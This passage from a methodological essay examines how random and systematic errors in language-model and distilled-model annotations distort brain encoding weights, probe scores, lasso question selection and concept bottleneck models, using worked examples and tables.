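The third row uses the share that Sun and colleagues found for their QA-Emb-style questions, which they tested on longer texts. If that share also applies to the podcast windows, the distilled model misses a third of LLaMA's yes answers. In the last row, the distilled model does worse than always answering no. These figures are averages over 674 questions, so the columns for rare properties could be much worse.

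Separate figures for yes and no answers would show whether a model favours one of them. In a credit-scoring example from *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model was strongly biased towards one of the two answers, but its accuracy of 50.7 per cent made it look as if the task was hard.

Variation between runs in the original answers also limits how high a match rate can be. Chekin and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mini label each of 5,000 candidate-job pairs five times. For seniority, the first label matched the majority of the five in 94.8 per cent of cases. A small model that had learned the majority label perfectly would match 94.8 per cent of single-run labels.

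### Agreement with the model and agreement with people

Both match rates count the language model's answers as correct, so a smaller model that copies its mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them. QA-Emb's answerers, for example, mistook chemistry for mathematics on one of the 54 datasets, and a perfect copy would make the same mistakes and get a match rate of 100 per cent.

Chekin and colleagues separately measured agreement with people, using 927 values that recruiters had confirmed or corrected while working with the system. GPT-5.2 mini agreed with 924 of them and the distilled model with 888, or 95.8 per cent. Nearly all of the loss was in seniority, where GPT-5.2 mini agreed with the recruiters in 117 of 120 cases and the distilled model in only 86. Imitation had made the answers on seniority unreliable, which the overall figure barely shows.

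The recruiters saw the distilled model's predictions before recording their own values, which probably raised their agreement with the model. They also recorded values only for selected candidates and features, perhaps more often when something looked wrong, which would lower agreement. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of the model's overall accuracy. The gap on seniority is better evidence, especially since the distilled model also reproduced the language model's labels least well on that feature.

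### How the two layers of error combine

A distilled answer can be wrong because the original answerer was wrong or because the copy departed from it. If the original is right with probability $a$, the copy matches it with probability $m$, and the two kinds of error are independent, the copy is right with probability

$$am + (1-a)(1-m)$$

The second term is needed because a yes/no question has only two possible answers, so the copy is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer. If $a$ and $m$ are both 90 per cent, the copy is right 82 per cent of the time.

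In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 windows mention a specific location. The original answerer says yes to 90 of these and wrongly says yes to 90 others. Suppose all the wrong yeses are among 180 windows that describe scenery without a specific location. The copy reproduces 90 per cent of the original's yes answers and 90 per cent of its no answers. In the independent case, the copy's disagreements with the original are spread evenly within the yes answers and within the no answers. In the shared case, scenery also misleads the copy, and every no that it changes to a yes is for a window about scenery.

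| | Windows | Original: yes | Copy: yes, independent errors | Copy: yes, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100 | 90 | 82 | 81 |
| Scenery only | 180 | 90 | 90 | 163 |
| Neither | 720 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 244 | 244 |

The two copies have the same match rate, almost the same accuracy (82.0 and 81.8 per cent) and almost the same share of correct yes answers (34 and 33 per cent, down from 50). But the first copy's mistakes are scattered, while the second copy is almost a scenery detector, answering yes to 91 per cent of the scenery windows and none of the 720 others. An embedding that places scenery and locations close together would produce the second pattern.

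Without assumptions about where the errors fall, $a$ and $m$ are a poor guide to the copy's accuracy. It would be 80 per cent if the copy differed from the original only where the original was right, and 100 per cent if it differed exactly where the original was wrong. Researchers should therefore check the copy's answers directly. This takes no extra labelling if they already have human answers for a sample of the texts, because the same labels can score both models.

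### Brain predictions from distilled answers

Benara and colleagues repeated their fMRI analysis with the distilled answers. Averaged over the three participants, the correlation with brain responses to the test stories was 0.114 with the original answers, 0.111 with distilled yes/no answers and 0.113 with distilled probabilities. Eng1000, the older set of word statistics, gave 0.097. In one participant, the correlation was higher with the distilled probabilities (0.142) than with the original answers (0.136).

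Replacing more than a tenth of the answers hardly changed the predictions. Benara and colleagues suggest that individual errors matter little because each prediction draws on many questions and windows. Another possible explanation is that the distilled answers predict brain activity because they come from RoBERTa. In the same study, the hidden states of BERT, a closely related model, reached 0.111 without any questions.

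RoBERTa summarises a window in 768 numbers, and each of the 674 heads combines those numbers differently. Together, the heads' outputs can preserve most of the information in the summary, including grammar and word frequency, whether or not each head answers its question correctly. Rounding each output to yes or no removes detail, but hundreds of rounded outputs together can still hold much of the information.

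To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could replace the trained heads with 674 random combinations of RoBERTa's hidden states and fit the same regression. If the correlation stayed near 0.11, the prediction score would not be evidence that the distilled model answers the questions.

### Interpreting an embedding with answers computed from it

The problem is worse when the target representation is the embedding that the classifiers read. The distilled answer to question $j$ for text $i$ is yes when $C_j(e_i)$ exceeds the threshold, where $C_j$ is the classifier for that question and $e_i$ is the embedding of the text. The answer therefore depends only on the embedding, and a probe trained on $e_i$ can predict it perfectly by relearning $C_j$. This would be true even if the training answers had been random, because the classifier would still be a function of the embedding.

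Suppose an embedding represents scenery but has no separate information about locations. The location classifier then learns to detect scenery. A researcher probes the embedding for the classifier's answers, gets a near-perfect score and concludes that the embedding encodes locations. Distillation has removed the evidence that could have contradicted this conclusion. The probe would have scored worse on the original language model's answers, because that model can use the text to distinguish locations from scenery.

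An encoding model has the same problem. Suppose a classifier outputs yes whenever one coordinate of the embedding is above its average. If the coordinate is normally distributed, its correlation with the answers is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, regardless of the question. The answers would explain 64 per cent of the coordinate's variance but would not show what the coordinate means.

The encoder also influences which questions CQG-MBQA uses. Sun and colleagues clustered 6.8 million texts by their UAE-Large-V1 embeddings, had GPT-4o-mini write questions that separate each cluster from the others, and kept the questions that did so best. The questions therefore favour distinctions that the encoder already makes, and are unlikely to cover a property that doesn't affect the clusters. This is harmless and probably useful for text search and clustering, but it would bias a study of what UAE-Large-V1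 represents towards finding that the questions fit its embeddings.

Using a different embedding as the target weakens the circularity but may not remove it. Text encoders often learn similar features from similar data, so the scenery direction in one may have a close counterpart in another. Brain recordings are further removed because no classifier takes them as input, but a distilled location column can still predict a voxel through features that have nothing to do with locations. The column can carry such features because, as *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* points out, a layer of a language model mixes many kinds.

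Researchers can check this by having the original language model answer the question for a sample of texts, selecting the texts where the distilled model's answer differs, and seeing which model's answers the target representation matches. If it matches the distilled model's answers even where people agree with the original model, the relation depends on features of the encoder that the question doesn't describe.

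## What random answer errors do to the estimates

An answer error is *random* if, among texts with the same true answer, it is unrelated to the rest of the text and to the target representation. For example, an answerer makes random errors if it misses one location in ten whether the passage is sad or funny, and whether or not the voxel responds to it. Random errors are the mildest kind, but they can still shrink a true weight, give weight to a question that doesn't matter, and change which questions a study keeps.

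### How one weight shrinks

Suppose a voxel's response $y$ depends only on whether a window mentions a location. With $t$ for the true answer,

$$y = b + w t + e$$

where $e$ covers everything else that affects the response and is unrelated to $t$ and to the answerer's errors. The researcher doesn't have $t$, only the recorded answer $a$. An ordinary regression on $a$ estimates

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a, y)}{\text{Var}(a)} = w\,\frac{\text{Cov}(a, t)}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

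The answerer says yes with probability $Se$ (its sensitivity) when the true answer is yes, and with probability $1 - Sp$ (one minus its specificity) when it is no. The difference between the two is $Se + Sp - 1$, so with prevalence $p$ the covariance is $p(1-p)(Se+Sp-1)$. The overall share of yes answers is $q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$, and the variance of a yes/no variable with this share is $q(1-q)$. The regression therefore multiplies the true weight by

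$$\frac{p(1-p)(Se+Sp-1)}{q(1-q)}$$

This shrinkage towards zero is called *attenuation*. In the earlier location example, $p$ is 0.1 and $Se$ and $Sp$ are both 0.9, so $q$ is 0.18 and the factor is 0.072 / 0.1476, or about 0.49. A true weight of 0.5 is therefore estimated as about 0.24.

The two-by-two table for that example gives the same number. Half of the 180 windows with a yes contain a location, as do 10 (1.2 per cent) of the 820 windows with a no. The regression therefore compares groups whose shares of locations differ by 48.8 percentage points, when it should compare groups that differ by 100. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) writes the factor as one minus the share of yes answers that are wrong, minus the share of no answers that are wrong, a form that goes back to a 1973 result by Aigner.

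| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weight multiplied by | Correlation of recorded with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.69 |

For a rare property, false yes answers cause nearly all of the reduction in the weight. If an answerer misses half of the locations but never reports one that isn't there, the weight keeps 95 per cent of its size. The misses do lower the correlation between the recorded and true answers. If the researcher rescales every column to the same variance before fitting, the weight is multiplied by this correlation. The column's correlation with the voxel is also multiplied by it.

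Textbook formulas for measurement error don't apply directly to yes/no answers, because they usually assume that the error is independent of the true value. A wrong answer to a true yes has to be a no, so the error depends on the truth, as *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) points out. For independent errors, *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the shrinkage factor as the variance of the true predictor divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, which equals the squared correlation between the recorded and true values. In the location example the squared correlation is 0.39, so the textbook formula would overstate the shrinkage.

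Farahat's own data come from economics. A language model with 7 billion parameters labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, and Farahat compared the labels with a field that employers had filled in. In the tenth of the postings where remote work was rarest, 60 of 3,562 jobs were remote according to the employers. The model wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of the other jobs as remote, but these were 10 of the 26 jobs it flagged. If the errors were random, the factor would be 1 − 0.38 − 0.01, or about 0.60, and the pay gap between remote and other jobs would shrink from 0.42 log points to 0.25. The gap Farahat found with the model's labels was only 0.14, mainly because the model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, which makes its errors systematic. The employers' field is also unreliable. Farahat checked the apparent false positives across the whole dataset, and 86 per cent were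 remote according to the text of the posting.

More data doesn't reduce attenuation. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when researchers treat machine-generated variables as exact, their confidence intervals have roughly the right width but the wrong centre. Each participant in the QA-Emb study contributed about 27,000 time points, and doubling that number would make the estimate of 0.24 more precise without moving it closer to 0.5.

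### How a correlated question gains weight

When the regression includes a second question, it can attribute to that question part of the effect lost from the first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 windows describe scenery, and 55 of these also mention a location. The true answers to the two questions then have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the voxel responds to locations but not to scenery, and that the answerer is always right about scenery but makes the same random errors about locations as before.

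| Recorded location answer | Scenery | Windows | Share that contain a location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 54 | 92% |
| Yes | No | 126 | 32% |
| No | Yes | 46 | 12% |
| No | No | 774 | 1% |

Among the windows where the model answered yes to the location question, those with scenery are nearly three times as likely as those without it to contain a real location. The voxel therefore responds more to them on average, and the regression gives scenery a positive weight.

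Let $r$ be the correlation between the recorded and true location answers and $\rho$ the correlation between the true location answers and the scenery answers. If every variable is standardised, meaning scaled to a variance of one, the shares of the true location effect that go to each question are

$$\text{location: } \frac{r(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2 r^2} \qquad \text{scenery: } \frac{\rho(1-r^2)}{1-\rho^2 r^2}$$

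With $r = 0.62$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the estimated effect of location is about 0.52 of its true effect, and scenery gains about 0.34. Without standardisation, the location and scenery weights are 0.41 and 0.34 of the true location weight. A map of these weights would show a region that responds almost as strongly to scenery as to locations.

The formulas assume a linear relation, a large sample and a regression without a penalty. They also assume that errors on location are unrelated to scenery, which is optimistic, because an answerer might find a location in a description of a valley that doesn't give one. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights and tends to spread them more evenly over correlated columns, so it doesn't remove the false weight.

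Scenery gets the larger standardised weight whenever the scenery answers track true locations better than the recorded location answers do ($\rho > r$). In the first table, $r$ is only 0.26 at a prevalence of 1 per cent, and many questions could have a $\rho$ above that. The false weight also depends on how accurately the answerer answers the scenery question. If it answered that question as badly as the location question (again with $r = 0.62$ and independent errors), location would keep a weight of 0.59 and scenery would gain only 0.20. Weight therefore tends to move from questions that are hard to answer to related questions that are easier.

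With more questions, the estimated weights approach

$$\hat{w} \to \Sigma_{aa}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{at}\,w$$

where $\Sigma_{aa}$ contains the covariances among the recorded answers and $\Sigma_{at}$ those between recorded and true answers. If all answers are correct, the two matrices are equal and cancel out. Otherwise each weight becomes a mixture of the true weights of several questions. Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, derive the corresponding formula for normally distributed errors and note that the resulting bias can enlarge a weight, shrink it or reverse its sign.

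The same problem is familiar in psychology and epidemiology, where researchers control for badly measured variables. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with swimming pool deaths, which rise with ice cream sales because both rise with temperature. They simulated 120 days and controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40 per cent of their variance came from the actual temperature. Ice cream sales still significantly predicted deaths in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations. Reliability is the squared correlation with the truth, so the location answers, at 0.39, are about as reliable as those heat ratings.

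Larger samples make false findings more likely, because they give the regression more power to detect the misattributed effect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5 per cent level finds an effect for a predictor that has none of its own. With 30,000 observations, true correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 for both predictors, the test is wrong 25 per cent of the time, rising to 76 per cent at a reliability of 0.4. QA-Emb has about as many time points per person, although consecutive brain measurements are related and carry less information than independent ones. Weight maps contain the same false weights, even though they usually involve no test of this kind.

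### Which questions a sparse model keeps

QA-Emb kept 29 questions and QA-35 kept 35, each from more than 600 candidates. Selection uses the recorded answers, so a question's rank depends on both how strongly the brain responds to the property and how well the answerer detects it. The lists are therefore not purely a summary of what the brain represents, although readers naturally take them as one.

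The lasso is the simplest selection method of this kind. It replaces the squared weights in the ridge penalty with their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The elastic net in QA-Emb combines the two penalties. If the columns are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso keeps a question only if its correlation with the response exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.09, and a voxel's response has a correlation of 0.14 with the true answers to a question about location and 0.10 with the true answers to a question about dialogue. The answerer is always right about dialogue, but its location answers have a correlation of 0.62 with the truth. The response's correlations with the answerer's answers are then 0.087 for location and 0.10 for dialogue, so the lasso drops location and keeps dialogue, even though the voxel is more closely related to location.

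A dropped question is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks the property. Dividing the threshold by the answerer's correlation with the truth gives the minimum true correlation a question needs to avoid being dropped. In this example, the minimum is 0.14 for location and would be 0.35 for a property with 1 per cent prevalence. A study that reported this minimum for each dropped question would show which ones are meaningful evidence that a property is absent.

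QA-Emb's version of the elastic net also keeps or drops each question for the whole brain. Benara and colleagues first compressed each person's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 components, then selected one set of questions for all the components. A question relevant only to a small region has a weak signal to begin with, and errors in its answers weaken that signal further.

Errors can also cause irrelevant questions to be selected. *Covariate Selection in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models With Measurement Error* (2014) cites results that the standard lasso may select too many predictors if they contain errors. *Measurement Error in Lasso* explains both failures. As error increases, a relevant predictor needs a larger effect to be selected, and the conditions that guarantee the right selection in a large sample become much stricter. One way to meet those conditions is for relevant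 and irrelevant predictors to be uncorrelated. Sørensen and colleagues call this unlikely in most applications, and it's untrue of hundreds of overlapping questions about stories. *MEBoost* (2017) concludes from their analysis that error distorts the selection of irrelevant predictors more than the selection of relevant ones. The theory assumes normally distributed errors, so its exact conditions don't apply to yes/no answers, but the scenery example shows that an irrelevant question can gain weight with such answers too.

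Stability selection, which Singh and colleagues used for QA-35, doesn't solve this, because every subsample of the data contains the same kinds of wrong answers at about the same rate. A question that the model answers badly can drop out of nearly every fit while a good substitute for it recurs, so the selection is reproducible but not necessarily correct.

Attenuation alone would lower the rank of a question that is hard to answer, so it can't explain why QA-Emb's question about skepticism or disbelief, which is difficult to judge from ten words, has the largest average weight. The true effect may be large, or the question may have gained weight from related questions that the answerer gets wrong even more often. Skepticism may also be rare, and unless the columns are standardised, a rare property can have a large weight and still change few predictions. Deciding between these explanations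 would require the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence for each question.

### Probes trained on wrong labels

Wrong answers affect both the training of a probe and its score. The effect on the score is easier to calculate. If a probe is right about the truth with probability $\alpha$ and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, the probe matches the labels with probability

$$s = \alpha(1-e) + (1-\alpha)e$$

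If 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random, a probe that is truly 95 per cent accurate scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86 per cent. A perfect probe scores 90 per cent. If the fraction of flipped labels, $e$, is known, the true accuracy is $(s-e)/(1-2e)$, where $s$ is the measured score.

A score above this limit is evidence that the answerer's errors are not all random. Suppose a human check shows that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, but the probe matches 94 per cent of the labels on new texts. The probe disagrees with only 6 per cent of the labels, so it must agree with a wrong label on at least 4 per cent of the texts. It has therefore reproduced at least 40 per cent of the answerer's mistakes. This would be very unlikely if the mistakes were random, so something in the representation predicts them.

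Accuracy is especially hard to interpret for rare properties. In the location example, 180 of the 1,000 labels are yes. A useless probe that always predicts no scores 82 per cent, only 8 points below the 90 per cent that a perfect probe scores. The perfect probe also seems to miss half of the locations, because 90 of the 180 windows labelled yes don't contain one.

Random label errors also distort comparisons between probes. If a model's hidden states allow 95 per cent accuracy on each of two properties, but 2 per cent of the labels are wrong for the first and 10 per cent for the second, the probe scores 93 per cent on the first and 86 per cent on the second. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents the first property more clearly. Comparing layers on a single question is safer, because the label error is the same for each layer and only shrinks the differences between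 them. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a true gap of 5 points between layers is measured as 4.

Training can be more forgiving. If true yes and no cases have the same flip rate, the probability that a text with representation $y$ has a yes label is

$$P(a=1 \mid y) = e + (1-2e)\,P(t=1 \mid y)$$

When the error rates for yes and no answers are equal and below one half, a yes label is more likely than a no label exactly when the true probability of yes is above one half. With enough data, a suitable probe can therefore learn the right boundary from labels that contain errors and become more accurate than those labels. Unequal error rates move the boundary. With a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, a yes label is more likely than a no label only when the true probability of yes is above 82 per cent, so the trained probe predicts yes too rarely. With little data,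 random errors also make the boundary less precise, and a very flexible probe may memorise the errors.

### Does pooling make the errors harmless?

QA-Emb's predictions hardly suffered when distilled answers replaced the original ones, which Benara and colleagues put down to pooling over many questions and windows.

Averaging across windows brings the recorded answers closer to the true ones only if the errors vary more from window to window than the true answers do. The training stories contain between five and six ten-word windows for every time point in the scan, and resampling blends their answers. Suppose each time point averages six windows. If the true location answer is the same for all six and the errors are independent, the correlation between recorded and true values rises from 0.62 to 0.89. The correlation stays at 0.62 if the errors also persist across the six windows. It also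 stays at 0.62 if both the true answers and the errors change independently from window to window, because averaging then removes as much signal as noise. Adjacent windows share nine of their ten words, so a language model that mistakes a person called Paris for the city will probably repeat the mistake until the name leaves the window. The actual correlation therefore lies between 0.62 and 0.89.

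Battaglia and colleagues analyse a related case, in which economists measure uncertainty about economic policy by the share of a month's newspaper articles that contain certain terms. Attenuation shrinks as the number of articles grows. If the true share has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, their formula gives a factor of 0.56 with 10 articles a month and 0.93 with 100. Adding articles helps because each one is a separate draw, which overlapping windows are not. Battaglia and colleagues also reanalysed a study of how chief executives spend their time, using only a tenth of the information about each executive. The usual estimate moved further from the one that accounts for measurement error, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the usual output.

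Pooling over questions protects predictions in a different way. Suppose the regression also includes several questions like the one about scenery. Each is always answered correctly, has a correlation of 0.5 with true locations, and is related to the other questions only through locations. The voxel still responds only to locations. The table gives prediction accuracy relative to a model with correct location answers, and the standardised weights as shares of the true effect.

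| Related questions added | Correlation with the response, relative to correct answers | Weight of location | Weight of each related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | none |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

With correct answers, location would have a weight of 1 and every other question a weight of 0 in all four rows. As the number of questions grows, the predictions get closer to those of the correct model but the weights get further from its weights, so good predictions don't show that the weights are right. The predictions improve because the other questions provide the missing information about locations, and the model can use that information only by shifting weight from location to those questions.

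QA-Emb's results fit this pattern but don't prove it. If 17 per cent of the original answers were yes, as in the similar question set that Sun and colleagues tested, random errors at the distilled model's rate of 11.5 per cent would cut the predictive correlation of a typical single column by about 40 per cent. The full model's correlation fell by 3 per cent. Pooling is one plausible reason for the smaller loss, and information that the distilled answers carry from RoBERTa is another. The comparison shows only that the prediction scores changed little. Fitting the model to each set of answers and correlating the two weight maps for each question would show whether the weights also changed little.

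Answer errors can distort different participants' weight maps in the same way, because the participants heard largely the same stories and the analysis used the same answers for each of them. If errors move weight from location to scenery in one person's map, they will do the same in another's, provided the two brains respond alike. Benara and colleagues report that the weight maps for their example questions are highly consistent between the two people whose brain responses the model predicted best, but this agreement doesn't rule out such distortion either.

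QA-Emb also combines answers from several language models. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, note that combining several imperfect labels may reduce errors but doesn't justify treating the result as error-free. In the location example, a majority vote of three models with independent mistakes would raise sensitivity and specificity from 90 to 97.2 per cent. The estimated weight would still be only 0.79 times its true value, or 0.26 times at a prevalence of 1 per cent.

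### Flipped labels in concept bottleneck models

Computer vision researchers have tested the effect of random errors by deliberately flipping labels. They used *concept bottleneck models*, which classify an image in two steps. The first part of the model predicts the answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions, called concepts, such as whether a bird has a grey back. The second part predicts the species from these answers alone. This second part resembles an encoding model, with the species in place of the brain response. But the first part learns the concepts from labels, so wrong labels affect it too.

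In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability and trained the models on the altered labels. One of the datasets contains photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 concepts.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
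| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Unlike in QA-Emb, the errors made the predictions much less accurate. Flipping just 10 per cent of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Accuracy held up better on a second dataset, of animal photographs, falling from 86.5 to 82.3 per cent at 20 per cent noise and to 41.9 per cent at 40 per cent. How well pooling protects against errors therefore depends on the task.

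The damage was also uneven. Although every concept had the same flip rate, about 23 per cent of the bird concepts accounted for most of the loss. At 40 per cent noise, accuracy on these fell to 39.6 per cent, which is worse than chance, while the others stayed at 98.6 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are especially hard to learn from noisy labels. If a concept is present in 1 per cent of cases, flipping 40 per cent of its labels raises the share of yes labels to about 40 per cent, and nearly all of those are wrong. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the greatest influence on the prediction all belonged to the vulnerable 23 per cent.

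Park and colleagues tracked the concept weights for one species, Le Conte's sparrow. At 20 per cent noise, the most influential concepts kept roughly the same order. At 40 per cent, those concepts lost much of their influence, and irrelevant concepts gained large weights. This resembles the movement of weight from location to scenery, but the result covers only one species, and the two parts of the model may have contributed to it in different ways.

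*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mislabelled concepts lowered performance by 25 per cent in some cases. It attributes some mislabelling to the random image crops often used in training, which can cut off a bird's tail that the label still describes. A ten-word window of text can likewise cut off the words needed to answer a question.

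Both studies used images. Park and colleagues expect their main findings to also hold for concept bottleneck models built on language models, but say that suitable text datasets with concept labels aren't yet systematically established.

The last column of the table comes closest to isolating the weights. Park and colleagues gave the trained models the correct value of every concept, which removed all errors from the inputs and left only what the models had learned from noisy labels. The model trained with 40 per cent noise still got the species wrong nearly half the time. The model trained with 10 per cent noise, an error rate close to that of QA-Emb's distilled answers, was right 98.4 per cent of the time, so its learned weights were still good enough to tell birds apart. Classification is an easier standard to meet than interpretation, because a classifier succeeds whenever the right species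 scores highest, even if some of that score comes from the wrong concepts.

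## What systematic answer errors do to the conclusions

Benara and colleagues tested QA-Emb's answerers on 54 datasets. The models did worst on the one about math research, because they also answered yes for most texts from other fields that use numbers and notation.

Answer errors are *systematic* if, among texts with the same true answer, they depend on other features of the text or are related to the target representation. Here they probably depend on notation, so a study that relied on these answers could conclude that a representation encodes mathematics when it encodes only notation.

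Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 1,000 texts and the model answers as follows.

| Texts | Number | Answerer: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics research | 100 | 95 |
| Other research with notation | 200 | 170 |
| No notation | 700 | 0 |

If a representation contains only whether a text has notation, a probe that predicts yes for every text with notation matches 96.5 per cent of the recorded answers. That probe is right about mathematics for only 80 per cent of the texts, while always answering no would be right for 90 per cent. If a representation instead separates mathematics research from everything else, the best probe on it is right about every text but matches only 82.5 per cent of the recorded answers. A researcher who judged by matches with the recorded answers would conclude that the notation representation encodes mathematics better.

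An encoding model can reduce the effect of these errors by including a question about notation. Suppose a voxel's response rises by 1 for texts with notation. If the model includes only the question about mathematics, that question gets a weight of 0.95. Adding a correctly answered notation question lowers the mathematics weight to zero. But with both questions, the model also underestimates the real effect of mathematics. A voxel whose response rises by 1 only for mathematics research gets a weight of 0.22 for mathematics and 0.14 for notation.

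### How another feature enters the weight

Let $t$ be the true answer to a question and $z$ another feature of the text. Suppose both affect the recorded answer $a$ and the response $y$:

$$a = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma z + u \qquad y = b + w t + v z + e$$

where $u$ and $e$ are unrelated to $t$, to $z$ and to each other. A regression of $y$ on $a$ alone then estimates

$$w\,\frac{\beta\,\text{Var}(t) + \gamma\,\text{Cov}(t,z)}{\text{Var}(a)} \;+\; v\,\frac{\beta\,\text{Cov}(t,z) + \gamma\,\text{Var}(z)}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

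The part with $v$ is the effect of the other feature, which the regression attributes to the question. If $t$ and $z$ are correlated, some of it would be there even with correct answers. The term $\gamma\,\text{Var}(z)$ comes from the answerer's use of $z$, and it remains even when $t$ and $z$ are unrelated and the true effect $w$ is zero.

In the location example, the answerer wrongly answers yes for 90 of the 900 windows without a location, and 180 of those 900 describe scenery. The 90 errors are spread evenly over the 900 windows if they are random, but all fall in the 180 scenery windows if scenery causes them. The table shows how much this difference changes the location weight when location is the only question.

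| Effect of location on the voxel | Effect of scenery | Weight with correct answers | Weight with random errors | Weight with scenery errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.15 |

When the voxel doesn't respond to scenery, both kinds of error only shrink the weight. In the other rows, the scenery errors produce a positive weight for a voxel that doesn't respond to locations, double a real weight, and reverse the sign of another. Sensitivity, specificity and kappa are the same for both answerers, so the researcher couldn't use them to detect these distortions.

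A correctly answered question about scenery would remove the invented weight in the second row, and QA-Emb's final set does include a question about physical environments and settings. But this works only for features that the question set covers, and someone writing questions about podcasts might not think of the feature that misleads the model. Camuffo and colleagues, for instance, found that cues of prestige in business research material shifted a model's annotations by 12 to 13 points. They warn that such errors can exaggerate or reverse an estimated relationship.

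Some systematic errors are harmless. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives an example from education in which systematic error in a predictor leaves the slope essentially unchanged, at 0.49. An error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the slope unchanged because it shifts only the baseline. Yes/no answers scored 0 or 1 can't have such an error, because a correct 1 can't go any higher.

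### More accurate annotators with worse estimates

In a probe the answers are the outcome, and errors that cancel out on average can still distort the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains this for a linear regression that predicts a model's answers from a feature $Z$. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in the answer, the slope is off by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(Z)}$$

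Suppose half of the cases have the feature, and the errors average $+\delta/2$ in those cases and $-\delta/2$ in the rest. The overall average error is zero, but the covariance between the error and the feature is $\delta/4$ and the variance of the feature is $1/4$, so the slope is off by $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a feature that has no effect seems to raise the share of yes answers by 10 percentage points.

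Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a case in which the more accurate annotators produce the more biased estimates. A researcher wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes an adverse event, such as a rash, and has an AI model look for the event in patients' notes. The simulation has 10,000 patients. Half of them receive the new drug ($X_1 = 1$) and the others a standard one ($X_1 = 0$), while $X_2$ is a normally distributed control variable. The true probability of the event follows

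$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = -1 + X_1 + X_2$$

so the true effect of the drug is 1.0. Yang and Wang then estimated the effect from the answers of three simulated annotators.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the standard one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the standard one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

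The annotator with random errors makes more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, but its estimate is closest to the truth. Under the simulation's formula, about 50 per cent of patients on the new drug and 30 per cent on the standard one have the event, a gap of 20 points. An annotator that misses a quarter of the events in the new-drug group records about 38 per cent there, which cuts the gap to about 8 points. One that misses events mainly in the standard-drug group widens the gap to about 27 points.

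For a probe, the drug corresponds to a feature of the representation. If an answerer misses locations mostly in texts where some hidden feature is strong, the probe gives that feature too little weight. The simulation shows that this can happen, but Yang and Wang chose the error rates, so it doesn't measure how large the problem is in practice.

They also reanalysed two published studies with eight open models in place of the human annotators. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States, whose essays human raters had scored. For essays on social studies, the human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, all statistically significant. GPT-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but produced only a modest effect. Gemma 3 27B produced the largest effect with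 a correlation of 0.65. If the models differed only in random error, GPT-oss-120B should have come closest to the human estimate.

The other study tested whether Russian state television links officials with good economic news more often than with bad. With labels from crowd workers, the difference in probability was about 0.24. The difference was also positive with labels from two GPT-oss models, but negative with labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Random errors at moderate rates would have shrunk the difference without reversing it, so the Gemma and Qwen labels must differ from the crowd's in a way related to whether the news was good or bad. The models weren't necessarily wrong, because implicit attribution is open to interpretation and crowd workers also make mistakes. But a claim about what a representation encodes could depend just as heavily on the choice of answerer.

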